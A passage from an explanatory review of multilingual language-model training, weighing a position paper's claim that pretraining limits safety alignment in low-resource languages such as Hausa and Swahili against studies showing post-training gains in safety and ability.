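Languages with the least text lost the fewest accuracy points but the largest share of their above-chance accuracy. That share also varied by model family, from 1.4% for TinyAya to 30.9% for Gemma 4, so the loss depends on how developers train the model. Part of the loss may come from the test itself, because the sentences were in a chat format only for the models with later training. Introducing the sentences with a short phrase in the same language recovered some of the lost accuracy, mainly in low-resource languages.

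### Whether pretraining sets the limit

If a model knows little of a language after pretraining, later training may have little to build on. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that pretraining is the bottleneck. It says later preference alignment can't work in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese, because reward models pick the better response only 49% to 50% of the time. Based on a review of 207 studies, it reports that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in these languages, while instruction following falls by 20 percentage points. It recommends building safety into pretraining instead, which it says reduces harm by 78% to 89%.

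The evidence from reward models is weaker than it looks. The figure matches Shen and colleagues' result for a reward model built on Llama 2, but researchers have rarely tested newer ones in languages like Hausa. Many current methods, including DPO and self-distillation, also don't need a separate reward model.

Such methods have made models much safer without changing pretraining. In Swahili, self-distillation cut Llama 3 8B's attack success rate by 94%, and MPO cut Llama 3.1 8B's by 71%, although a gap with English remained. These results contradict the claim that training after pretraining can't work. They don't show which approach is better, because the position paper's figures of 78% to 89% come from different tests.

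Later training can also improve ability. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) trained Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models on mathematics and on API calling (writing commands for other software) in different numbers of languages. Adding languages helped low-resource languages most. The only clear harm came when the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, learned API calling in more than four or five languages. Competition for capacity may therefore limit later training mainly in very small models. In Dobler and colleagues' experiment, training on puzzles in the language of the test raised scores more in Swahili than in French.

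The evidence supports this position better for open-ended writing. When Yang and colleagues trained a model to give more helpful answers by choosing among its own responses, it improved far less in Swahili than in English. Qwen3 8B also gave many invalid answers in Swahili after safety training, which suggests the same limit.

Testing the claim directly would require changing the pretraining while keeping the later training the same. Shen and colleagues came close by comparing Llama 2 with ALMA, which had extra multilingual pretraining. The extra pretraining helped high- and low-resource languages equally, so the gap between them did not change.
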